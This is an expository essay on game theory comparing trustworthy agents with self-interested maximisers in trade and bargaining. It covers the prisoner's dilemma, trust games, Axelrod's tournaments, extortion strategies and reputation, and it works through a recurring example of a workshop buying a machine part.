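# When trustworthy, predictable agents do better than unpredictable maximisers in bargaining, alliances and trade

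## What is being compared, and the games used to compare it

Trade, alliances and joint projects all require one party to rely on another that could gain by letting it down. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have long argued over whether maximisers or trustworthy agents do better in such dealings. A maximiser chooses afresh each time whatever best serves its own goal, even if that means breaking an agreement, while a trustworthy agent can be counted on to keep its word. The maximiser has more options at every step, but the extra options can leave it worse off, because other parties decide what to offer an agent by considering what it will do with its options.

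Suppose, for example, that a workshop needs a machine part that is worth 100 to it. The part costs the seller 40 to make, the price is 70, and the workshop must pay before the part ships. If the sale goes through, each side gains 30. If the seller keeps the money and makes nothing, it gains 70 and the workshop loses 70. Suppose also that no court will intervene, the two will never deal again, and nobody else will hear what happened. A maximising seller would then keep the money. The workshop can predict this, so it never orders, and each side misses out on a gain of 30.

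If the workshop puts the chance of delivery at p, an order brings it 30p − 70(1 − p) = 100p − 70 on average, so it should order whenever p is above 0.7. Below 0.7, it does not order, even if the seller is honest.

In *The fundamental problem of exchange*, Greif (2000) argues that people can trade only if they recognise a deal that would benefit both sides and can then commit to carrying it out. He treats easing this difficulty as the purpose of a society's institutions. The difficulty is not limited to payment in advance, because, as his *A Primer in Game Theory* points out, some time always passes between one side's giving and the other's, so one side has to rely on a promise for a while.

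### Predictable, trustworthy, bounded

People who praise reliability tend to treat three different properties as one. A predictable agent behaves in ways others can forecast from what they know about it. A trustworthy agent keeps agreements even when breaking them would benefit it. A bounded agent pursues its goals only within fixed limits, such as never breaking a promise.

The maximising seller is perfectly predictable as long as everyone can see its payoffs, because it cheats when cheating pays. If a court fines sellers 50 for non-delivery, keeping the money without shipping brings 70 − 50 = 20 and an honest sale brings 30, so the seller ships. James (2001), in *The Trust Paradox*, surveyed the remedies that economists had proposed for problems of this kind and found that virtually all of them change the game so that cooperation pays. He saw a paradox in this, because trusting someone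 means accepting that they could do harm, so an incentive that removes the danger also removes the trust. The workshop may not care as long as the part arrives, but if the incentives change, the seller may cheat again.

Suppose the seller can make only one part a week, and a second customer sometimes offers a price r for that part after the workshop has paid. The seller can keep the workshop's 70, pay the fine, make the part and sell it to the second customer, for a profit of 70 − 50 − 40 + r, or r − 20. That beats the 30 it would earn by delivering to the workshop whenever r is above 50. Only the seller sees r. If offers above 50 come in four weeks out of ten, the chance of delivery is 60 per cent. The workshop needs at least 70 per cent, so it stops ordering. The fine goes to the court and does not compensate the workshop. The seller has followed the same rule throughout, but it became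 unpredictable to the workshop because its conduct now depends on payoffs the workshop cannot see.

A trustworthy seller ships in all ten weeks and turns down a better offer in four of them. Whether it gets anything in return depends on what the workshop knows. Predictability, unlike trustworthiness, depends on the observer as well as the seller, so an honest seller that buyers can't distinguish from the others sells no more than the others do.

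Philosophers often ask for more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes Annette Baier's view that we merely rely on an alarm clock and are disappointed when it fails, whereas a person we trust can betray us. Many philosophers therefore make motive part of trustworthiness. For Russell Hardin, that motive is self-interest, and a trustworthy person looks after our interests because they want the relationship to continue. Critics reply that he has described only reliability. For the sale of a machine part, it seems enough to judge conduct, by whether the agent keeps the agreement even when breaking it would benefit them overall. But Hardin's self-interested partner fails even that test, because they have no reason to keep the agreement once the relationship is no longer worth maintaining.

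Trust also differs from the cooperation it may bring about. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) criticises earlier game theory for measuring trust by the amount of cooperation, which confuses a cause with its outcome. It instead models trust as reduced monitoring of the other party. Two parties can cooperate under constant inspection without trusting each other. But if checking on the seller and taking it to court would cost the workshop 35, more than the whole gain of 30, there is no sale, with or without a fine. The workshop can still buy from a seller that needs no checking.

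An agent that cooperates unconditionally is completely predictable, but any maximiser can exploit it. A trustworthy agent doesn't have to cooperate unconditionally. It can keep every agreement it makes and still refuse to make one with a known cheat, or treat an agreement as over once the other side has broken it.

How much boundedness helps others predict an agent depends on what the limit covers. A seller that will never deal in weapons is bounded, but that limit doesn't help the workshop predict what will happen to its order for a machine part. A limit that covers the order makes the seller more predictable but leaves it less room for judgment. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's language model Claude should behave, says clear rules make conduct predictable in advance and violations easier to identify. But Anthropic reserves its absolute rules,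 or "hard constraints", for some especially high-stakes behaviours, because people and models can apply rules badly in situations nobody anticipated. For example, a seller that never breaks a promise will ship the part to the workshop even if a hospital needs the same part that day.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Game theorists have a standard model for the case in which both sides could cheat. Two agents each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (do their part in a joint venture) or to defect (take the gain without doing their part). Kuipers (2023), in *AI and Society*, uses the customary payoffs, with the row agent's first in each pair:

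| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, defecting gives 5 and cooperating gives 3. If the other agent defects, defecting gives 1 and cooperating gives 0. Defection is better either way, so two maximisers both defect and get 1 each instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because of the order of its payoffs, from highest to lowest: temptation (5), mutual cooperation (3), mutual defection (1) and being exploited (0). In this version, mutual cooperation also beats taking turns at exploiting each other, which would average 2.5 each.

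Barter has the same structure. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill has a blue cap and wants Rose's red one, Rose wants his, and each must decide whether to hand over a cap or keep it. If each values the other's cap at three times their own, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0.

Mutual defection is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no party can gain by changing its own strategy alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and a game may have several. The primer's example is two approaching drivers who must each pick a side of the road. There is one equilibrium where both keep left and another where both keep right, and which one a country gets depends on what its drivers expect of each other. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, whatever the players expect of each other.

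Kuipers thinks the gloomy result comes from describing the situation badly, because the payoffs leave out trustworthiness. He argues that maximisers will cooperate if we add a reward for cooperating and a penalty for defecting. With the numbers above, the reward and penalty must add up to more than 2. He concedes that the fix is sensitive to the values chosen. James had already noted a deeper problem with such fixes, which is that one can always assume preferences that produce the outcome one wants. James's objection seems right, and it is a reason to use the payoffs only for gains such as money, goods or security, and to treat an agent's attitude to its promises as a separate fact, which others may or may not be able to find out.

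In the sale of the machine part, only the seller could cheat, a situation which the trust game models. In the primer's version, the first player can stay out and get 0.5, leaving the second player with nothing, or it can rely on the second player. The second player then either honours the trust, and each gets 1, or cheats and gets 2, while the first player gets 0. We can solve the game by reasoning backwards. Once relied on, the second player cheats because it prefers 2 to 1. The first player foresees this and stays out, so the second player gets nothing.

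Being known to be honest helps an agent that moves second in a trust game, but not one that plays a single prisoner's dilemma against a maximiser. In the prisoner's dilemma, the maximiser defects regardless and the honest agent gets 0. In the trust game, the honest agent gets 1 if everyone knows it will do its part, and 0 otherwise. A maximiser in its place would still get 0.

Trustworthy agents lose their advantage when nobody knows whom they are dealing with. If agents meet at random, once and anonymously, and a share q of them cooperate while the rest defect, a cooperator can expect 3q and a defector 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. The defector is ahead by 1 + q for any value of q. In a population with nine cooperators to every defector, a cooperator can expect 2.7 and a defector 4.6.

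People behave better in anonymous encounters than this arithmetic suggests, but the defector still comes out ahead. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) reports an experiment that ruled out reputation, contracts and punishment. Both players started with 10 dollars. The first could send any part of it to an anonymous second player, the experimenters tripled whatever was sent, and the second player could return any amount. If both players were self-interested, no money should change hands. According to EconPort's handbook page on the study, also titled *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 first movers sent something. They sent 5.16 dollars on average and got back roughly half a dollar less than that. Of the 28 second movers whose partners had sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more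 than their partner had sent.

Those who returned nothing kept the most money. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) states that trustworthiness never pays in money in one-shot interactions, and that the return to trusting is around zero. The experiment is good evidence that many people are trustworthy even when it costs them money, but it provides no evidence that they profit from it.

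Even in a single round, the outcome changes if both players have a third move, walking away, which leaves each with 2 if either chooses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium, because a player who expects defection does better to leave. A known defector therefore earns at most 2 from any sensible player, while two agents who know each other to be honest earn 3.

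### What it means to outcompete

The claim that reliable agents outcompete maximisers can mean that they earn more in total, attract more partners or get better terms, or that their way of acting spreads through a population. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another.

The machine part example already distinguishes some of them. A cheat who finds a customer makes 70, and an honest seller makes 30 per sale, so the honest seller needs three customers for each of the cheat's to be ahead on total earnings. The terms depend on how likely the buyer thinks delivery is. A workshop that puts the chance at 90 per cent will pay up to 90 for the part, and one that puts it at 75 per cent will pay up to 75. A convincing cheat can therefore get a higher price too.

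Earning the most is different from beating each opponent. In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a computer tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, had the highest average score without outscoring its opponent in any pairing, as Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) recount in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*.

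Tit-for-tat can lose to a defector head to head and still outscore it in a tournament, as ten-round matches with the standard payoffs show. Against an agent that always defects, tit-for-tat loses 9 to 14. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, and two defectors earn 10 each. If five of each play in a tournament where everyone meets everyone, each tit-for-tat player totals 165 and each defector 110. The result depends on how many players use tit-for-tat. A single tit-for-tat player among nine defectors totals 81 to their 94 each, but two among eight defectors total 102 each to the defectors' 98. Hilbe and colleagues add that tit-for-two-tats, a more forgiving strategy, would have won Axelrod's first tournament if anyone had entered it.

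One classification sorts successful strategies into partners, which aim to share the payoff of mutual cooperation but hit back when exploited, and rivals, which aim never to earn less than the opponent. An agent that always cooperates is neither, and is called submissive. In experiments, a program playing an extortionate (rival) strategy outscored every person it faced, but a generous program earned more on average because people cooperated with it more.

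A strategy spreads through a population when it earns more than the others, and its spread can leave everyone poorer. When agents meet once and anonymously, defectors earn more than cooperators whatever the mix of the two, so imitation lowers the payoff from 3 each to 1 each. Hilbe and colleagues also find that small populations favour rivals, since an agent there only needs to earn more than a few others. The maximiser will therefore look more impressive to someone who takes "outcompete" to mean "end up ahead of this one opponent" than to someone who adds up earnings over many partners.

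### Questions for a real case

The workshop's sale went wrong under assumptions that often don't hold. Judging a real case therefore requires knowing whether the parties will meet again and how much each values the next round relative to this one, because cheating now may bring losses later. It also requires knowing who will hear of a breach. If nobody else does, a cheat can find a new victim every week, and reputation (what third parties believe about an agent because of its past conduct) gives no protection.

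It also matters whether a partner can see an agent's disposition, its standing tendency to act in a certain way, before having to rely on it. If buyers cannot tell an honest seller from a cheat, both get the same orders at the same price.

The loss from a breach varies widely from case to case. With the standard payoffs, an agent gains 2 by cheating a cooperator and loses 2 a round if play collapses into mutual defection. In a prisoner's dilemma in the primer, it gains 4 by cheating and loses 9 a round after the collapse. Both games have the same single equilibrium when played once, but an agent that expects further rounds has much more to lose in the primer's version.

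The last question is whether power between the parties will shift. An agreement that suits two equals may not survive when one of them can do without the other. Hilbe and colleagues describe an experiment in which one randomly chosen player could replace a co-player every ten rounds with someone who was sitting out and earning nothing. Players with that option learned to keep their partners cooperating while cooperating substantially less themselves.

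## When repeated dealings make cheating unprofitable

The workshop never ordered its machine part because the seller would have lost nothing by keeping the money and not delivering. Now suppose the workshop needs a part every month and will never again order from a seller that fails to deliver. The seller can take 70 once by not delivering, or earn 30 a month by delivering for as long as the arrangement lasts, so its choice depends on how much it cares about the later months.

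Economists express this with a discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next round of dealings relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a profit of 30 next month counts as 27 today, and the same profit a month later counts as 24.3. An endless run of such profits is worth 30 + 30δ + 30δ² + …, or 30/(1 − δ). The seller delivers if this total is at least 70, which requires a δ of at least 4/7, or about 0.57.

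The discount factor δ is lower when the seller is more impatient or the dealings are more likely to end. If the seller values a guaranteed payment next month at 95 per cent of the same payment today, and the workshop has a 10 per cent chance of closing in any month, δ is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

### The threshold for cooperation

The same reasoning works when both sides can cheat. Write T for the temptation payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being exploited, with the standard values 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever, a rule that game theorists call grim trigger. A player that keeps cooperating gets R every round, worth R/(1 − δ). A player that defects gets T now and P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

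R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. In the primer's game, where a cheater gains 4 and then loses 9 a round once cooperation collapses, it is 4/13, or about 0.31. The threat to stop cooperating is credible because once both players expect defection, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

A buyer can lower the threshold by paying more. At a price of p, the workshop's seller earns p − 40 from an honest sale and p from cheating, so it delivers if δ is at least 40/p. A seller with a δ of 0.5 would cheat at a price of 70 but deliver at 80. The workshop values the part at 100, so it still gains 20 on each order at the higher price.

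So far the victim always notices a breach. Often it can't be sure. A part may fail after a month, for instance, and the workshop may not know whether the seller used cheap steel or its own machine was at fault. Let m be the chance that the partner detects a breach. A single breach gains T − R now. With probability m it also costs R − P in every later round, a loss worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Cooperation therefore holds if

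δ·m·(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R).

For the standard payoffs this simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + m). The table gives the threshold for several detection rates. Its last column shows how many rounds the dealings must last on average to meet that threshold, assuming the agents discount the future only because the dealings may end.

| Chance of detection | Discount factor needed | Average number of rounds needed |
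|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 21 |

The same thresholds apply to an agent that plans to cheat every round until someone catches it. For example, with m = 0.25 and δ = 0.8, this plan and permanent cooperation are each worth 15.

The calculation assumes that every breach is equally likely to be detected. Even if the average detection rate is high, a maximiser that can tell in advance which breaches will go unnoticed cheats only when it won't be caught.

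### What the folk theorem promises

Maximisers who meet these thresholds can sustain cooperation, but they won't necessarily do so. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, neither gains by cooperating alone, so permanent defection is an equilibrium at any discount factor. According to the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, almost any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce is possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by always defecting.

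Some of these equilibria are very unequal. Suppose that one player defects in every second round, the other always cooperates, and any departure from this pattern ends cooperation for good. With the standard payoffs, the first player averages 4 per round and the second 1.5. The model leaves out resentment, so the second player keeps cooperating because 1.5 is better than the 1 per round it would get if cooperation ended. This arrangement is an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least about 0.85.

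The folk theorem therefore doesn't imply that patient agents will cooperate, or that they will share the gains evenly if they do. The outcome depends on what each agent expects the other to do, as with the drivers choosing a side of the road. Predictability may help even without trustworthiness, because two agents that can predict each other's behaviour are less likely to both defect because of a misunderstanding.

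### A known last round

Cooperation between maximisers also requires that nobody knows when the dealings will end. Suppose two players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. If both cooperate throughout, each earns 30. A player who defects only in round ten earns 32 if the other still cooperates, and there is no later round in which the other can retaliate. Both therefore plan to defect in round ten, and each can now expect 28. But if both will defect in round ten whatever happens, cooperating in round nine brings no later reward, so both defect there too and expect 26. The same reasoning applies to round eight and to every round before it, until both defect from the start and earn 10. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, a study of how strategies evolve, treats mutual defection as the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is known and finite.

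By this argument, the workshop should stop ordering at once if it knew when a maximising seller would retire. But the argument requires each side to be certain that the other is a maximiser, and even a small chance that one of them always reciprocates can keep cooperation going until near the end. The argument also fails when the ending is uncertain, because there is no known last round to reason back from. The chance that dealings will stop then only lowers the discount factor.

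### Axelrod's tournaments

Permanent retaliation is the harshest response to a breach but not necessarily the best, and the folk theorem allows many others. Axelrod used his tournaments to look for a good rule. For the first, reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), he invited specialists to submit programs. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit-for-tat won with an average of 504 points a match. Constant mutual cooperation would give each player 600 points, and constant mutual defection 200.

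Tit-for-tat won again when Axelrod held a second tournament, with 63 programs including the random one. The entrants had his analysis of the first tournament. They didn't know how long any match would last, but the announced rules gave a 0.346 per cent chance of ending after each move, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.9965.

Axelrod concluded from these results that a successful program was "nice", meaning it was never the first to defect. It retaliated when the other side defected and forgave once the other side resumed cooperation. It didn't try to outscore its opponent, and it was simple enough for the opponent to understand. A trustworthy agent could follow all of these rules.

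It is less clear how far the lessons extend beyond Axelrod's own tournaments. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed the first tournament and stressed the role of two "kingmakers", programs that finished low but decided the order at the top. In their score table, tit-for-tat took 597 points from its match with one kingmaker, listed as DO, while six of the other seven nice programs took between 158 and 309. Without the scores from matches with DO, the third-placed program would have finished first, with 7,130 points to tit-for-tat's 6,971.

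The tournament's format also affected which program won. Rapoport and colleagues divided the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent the winner of each group to a final. Tit-for-tat won in 11 per cent of the 756,756 possible divisions, while the programs listed as T&C and S&R won in 30 and 25 per cent.

Rapoport and colleagues class both of these programs as nice, but each beat tit-for-tat by 600 points to 595, exactly the score that results from cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. They beat most of the other nice programs by the same small margin. Their success in the new format therefore seems to owe a good deal to the known last round, which rewards cheating at the end rather than niceness.

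Payoffs also affect how hard it is to cooperate. Rapoport and colleagues cite experiments by Anatol Rapoport, who submitted tit-for-tat, and Al Chammah, in which cooperation ranged from 26.8 to 77.4 per cent across seven versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The version with the least cooperation paid 50 for exploiting a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, −1 for mutual defection and −50 for being exploited. Its discount threshold is 49/51, or about 0.96, compared with 0.5 in Axelrod's game.

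The second tournament has held up better. For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues recovered the original programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the runs, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. But the mix of entries favoured both strategies, because programs cooperated in 75 per cent of their moves and many entrants had designed theirs to resemble tit-for-tat or work well with it.

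When Knight and colleagues put the original entries into a field of 272 strategies, the best of them, Borufsen's program, came sixteenth, and tit-for-tat finished lower. Most of the leaders were programs trained by machine learning, which cooperated with one another and appeared to exploit weaker strategies. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, examined 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all conditions. A nice, retaliating rule does well among others like it, but in a field with many exploitable players, strategies that exploit them also do well.

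### Mistakes and the limit of forgiveness

A more basic weakness of tit-for-tat is that it can't recover from a mistaken defection. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. In the next round the other copies the defection, while the first copies the other's earlier cooperation. They keep swapping roles, with one getting 5 and the other 0 each round, so each averages 2.5 instead of 3. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes this as a deadlock with no real hope of escape.

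Only another mistake breaks the pattern, and that mistake may lead the pair into mutual defection rather than back to cooperation. Over a long enough match, they spend a quarter of the rounds in each of the four possible outcomes, so each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 per round, however rare the mistakes are.

Mistakes do more damage under grim trigger, in which a player never cooperates again once the other has defected. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, cooperation between two such players lasts about 50 rounds on average. According to *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, a cooperative strategy must return to cooperation quickly after a mistake without letting defectors exploit it too much when moves can go wrong.

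One way to restore cooperation after an accidental defection is to forgive some defections. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other side has cooperated, and cooperates with probability q after the other side has defected. It is difficult to choose a q high enough to repair accidents but too low to make deliberate cheating profitable.

An opponent that defects once and then goes back to cooperating, whatever happens next, gains T − R, or 2, from the defection. In the following round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, and if it does, the opponent loses R − S, or 3. Both then cooperate again. A patient opponent doesn't benefit from defecting as long as 3(1 − q) ≥ 2, so q can be at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), which is 1/3 here.

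A permanent defector gets 5 when the generous player forgives and 1 when it retaliates, an average of 1 + 4q. That average is at most 3 when q is at most 1/2, which is a looser limit than 1/3, so the 1/3 limit is the one that matters here.

A less patient opponent gives less weight to later retaliation, which lowers the limit to 1 − 2/(3δ). The limit is about 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 2/3. When δ is below 2/3, even ordinary tit-for-tat fails to deter a single defection, although grim trigger still deters it down to δ = 0.5. But under grim trigger one mistaken defection ends cooperation permanently, so a player who uses it to deter impatient opponents can't recover from mistakes.

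Generosity within the limit helps a great deal. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, two generous players with q = 1/3 cooperate about 97 per cent of the time in the long run and average 2.97 a round. A higher q invites cheating. At q = 1/2, an opponent that defects in every second round averages 3.25, while the generous player averages 2. A reliable agent can therefore lose out by being too forgiving, even with partners that would have cooperated had it been slightly stricter.

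Moderately generous strategies also do well in simulations. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with three strategies* (2015) describes a simulation that began with 99 randomly chosen strategies and one close to tit-for-tat. Each strategy set the probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the opponent defected. The near tit-for-tat strategy eventually declined, and generous tit-for-tat drove all the others to extinction.

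Mistakes also change the tournament results. When Knight and colleagues gave each move in Axelrod's second tournament a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, the average rate of cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. The winner cooperated 61 per cent of the time, slightly below the average. Knight and colleagues warn that this test is a little unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have prepared for errors if the rules had mentioned them.

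### Extortion

A player can also exploit an opponent's willingness to adapt. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) introduced zero-determinant strategies, which are rules based only on the last round that fix a relationship between the two players' long-run scores whatever the opponent does. An extortionate rule guarantees that its user's gain over the mutual defection payoff of 1 is a chosen multiple of the opponent's gain.

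The table shows their example with a multiple of 3. The second column gives the chance that the extortioner cooperates next, and the third gives the difference between that chance and the extortioner's last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

| Last round | Chance of cooperating next | Change from last move | Extortioner's gain over 1, minus 3 × opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
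| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the change in the third column is the number in the last column divided by 26. Over a long match, the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever, so the changes must average zero. The last column must then average zero too, so the extortioner's gain is three times the opponent's. Press and Dyson proved this with determinants, hence the name, but the argument here is simpler.

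An opponent that takes the extortioner's rule as given and maximises its own payoff will always cooperate, which earns it about 1.91 a round and the extortioner about 3.73. If it always defects, both get 1. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family of strategies, but with a multiple of 1, so both players gain equally.

The extortioner does well against a maximiser because its rule is fixed, and an opponent that understood the rule would know exactly how likely it was to cooperate in each round. But it isn't trustworthy, since it defects after an average of 2 in every 13 rounds in which both players cooperated. The opponent's best hope is that the extortioner will reconsider. Press and Dyson compare this case to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. The extortioner loses three points for each point the opponent gives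 up by resisting, but resistance achieves nothing if the extortioner never changes its rule.

Extortion does much worse when extortioners meet one another. Each one's gain would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero, so they earn 1 each. In *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a commentary on Press and Dyson, Stewart and Plotkin (2012) described generous strategies from the same family. These use the mutual cooperation payoff as their reference point. If the scores fall below it, the opponent loses only a fraction χ of what the generous player loses. Two generous players cooperate fully and earn 3 each with the standard payoffs.

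Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out what happens when players copy whoever earns more. A generous strategy accepts a loss when an opponent defects, but makes the opponent lose a fraction χ of that amount. In a population of N players, under weak selection, no rival strategy has a better than random chance of displacing a generous one if χ is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1). This threshold is 0.58 for ten players, 0.51 for a hundred and close to one half for a very large population, so the opponent must lose at least about half as much as the generous player. With only two players, χ must be 1, so the strategy cannot be generous.

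Their simulations agreed with the formula. Populations of 100 that started with extortionate strategies moved towards generous ones. When any strategy with a one-round memory could appear, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) likewise found that coercive zero-determinant strategies are unstable and evolve into less coercive ones.

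This result depends on extortioners having to deal with each other. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) notes that extortion has much better prospects if the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it. A large firm that deals with many small suppliers, and never with another firm like itself, may be in a similar position.

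People don't always respond to extortion as a maximiser would. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, found that subjects refused to cooperate fully with extortioners, even though this reduced their own earnings. It reduced the extortioners' earnings by more, so generosity earned more than extortion.

Other experiments have limited that finding. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) reported that extortion can outperform generosity. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* found that a prize for finishing ahead of the opponent helps extortion survive, because extortioners then have less reason to give way. The case for generosity is therefore strongest when agents meet many others like themselves and care about their total earnings.

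### A patient maximiser keeps its agreements too

Cooperation in this kind of game doesn't require anyone to be trustworthy. A maximising seller with a discount factor above 0.57 delivers the workshop's part every month because the next order is worth more than the money in hand. A trustworthy seller also delivers every month, so the workshop has no reason to prefer either, and it couldn't tell which one it has even after ten years of punctual delivery.

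If partners respond only to an agent's past moves, a maximiser can always do at least as well as a trustworthy agent by making the same moves and departing from them only when it expects to gain. Suppose that two agents with a δ of 0.7 are cooperating at the standard payoffs, and that the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 9 for one round only. An agent that cheats in that round gains 6 immediately but loses 2 in every later round, a loss with a present value of 0.7 × 2/0.3, or about 4.67. A maximiser would therefore break the agreement for a net gain of about 1.33, which a trustworthy agent would forgo.

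The trustworthy seller can do better than a maximiser only if the workshop knows which kind of seller it is. The workshop could then keep ordering from the trustworthy seller until that seller retires, while a maximiser with the same retirement date would lose its orders at once. With a δ of 0.5, the workshop would have to pay a maximiser 80 to keep it honest, so a trustworthy seller could win the order at any price between 40 and 80, such as 70. But the workshop can't identify a trustworthy seller from a long run of ordinary orders if a maximiser would have filled them all too.

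## Building a reputation that wins partners

A long record of on-time deliveries can be worth a lot to the workshop's seller if other customers hear of it, even though it may not prove that the seller is trustworthy.

Suppose the seller serves a new customer every month and none orders twice, so a customer it cheats can't punish it by withholding later orders. Each later customer has a chance q of having heard about an earlier breach, and doesn't order if it has. With δ at 0.9, honest sales at 30 a month are worth 300. A seller that cheats gets 70 now and another 70 from every later customer that hasn't heard, which is worth 70 + 630(1 − q). Honesty is more profitable if q is at least about 0.64. If q is lower, a maximising seller cheats one customer after another.

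### Helping those who have helped others

Reputation can also support favours that nobody returns directly. In what biologists call indirect reciprocity, one agent helps another, and a third later helps the first because of it. Suppose the firms in a town lend each other machines in emergencies. A loan costs the lender 20 and saves the borrower 50. Every month each firm makes one request to a random firm and receives one from a random firm. A firm lends unless it knows that the borrower has refused someone before.

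If nearly all firms lend, a lender nets 50 − 20 = 30 a month. A firm that always refuses saves the 20 but can borrow only from firms that don't know its record, so it gets 50(1 − q), where q is now the chance of knowing a stranger's record. At q = 0.6 the refuser gets 20 a month, less than a lender, but at q = 0.3 it gets 35, which is more. Lending is more profitable if q is above 0.4. For a cost c and a benefit b, the condition is q > c/b, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund derived in 1998. The condition for two firms that deal only with each other has the same form, δ > c/b, with their patience δ in place of q.

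The arrangement has a weak point because a firm that turns away a known refuser has itself refused somebody. If the record shows only the refusal, the firm saves 20 now but loses an average of 50q when it next needs a machine. It would do better to lend whenever q is above 0.4, and then refusers could borrow from everyone. The record therefore has to include why a firm refused, not just how often. A trustworthy agent that stops dealing with cheats likewise risks being mistaken for one.

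People use strangers' records mostly to protect themselves. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues, 2012) reports two experiments in which students learned about a partner's past conduct, decided whether to trust the partner, and could punish a betrayal. The students used the record to reduce their own risk of loss. They didn't punish people simply for having cheated others, and they cooperated more with cheats they had punished than with cheats they hadn't. Under the theory these results support, people should also care more about how a partner has treated them than about how it has treated others. An agent that cheats outsiders may therefore keep the trust of a partner it has always treated well.

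### Why maximisers imitate trustworthy agents

Cooperation unravelled from a known last round because each player was certain that the other was a maximiser. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) removes that certainty. In its model, one player thinks there is a small chance μ that its opponent can only play tit-for-tat. The opponent is in fact a maximiser, and must decide when to reveal this by departing from tit-for-tat.

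If the maximiser defects after the other player has cooperated, it reveals that it isn't a tit-for-tat player. The backward argument then applies, and both defect until the end. With the standard payoffs, the maximiser gains at most 4 points from this, counting only points above the 1 a round that each player gets from mutual defection.

If the maximiser copies tit-for-tat instead, the other player has a reason to keep cooperating, since a real tit-for-tat player would repay it with 2 points every round. With n rounds left, this gamble is worth at least 2μn points to the other player, less a small fixed loss in case of betrayal. Tit-for-tat never finishes more than 5 points behind its opponent, so by copying it the maximiser can secure nearly as much. After all the fixed losses, imitation is worth at least 2μ(n − 2) − 8 points, which exceeds 4 if

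n > 2 + 6/μ.

At μ = 0.1, the maximiser behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player while more than 62 rounds remain, and at μ = 0.01 while more than 602 remain. The upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects doesn't depend on the length of the match, so a long enough match is almost entirely cooperative. Kreps and colleagues say their bounds are loose. In one example, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although it should occur only in the last one.

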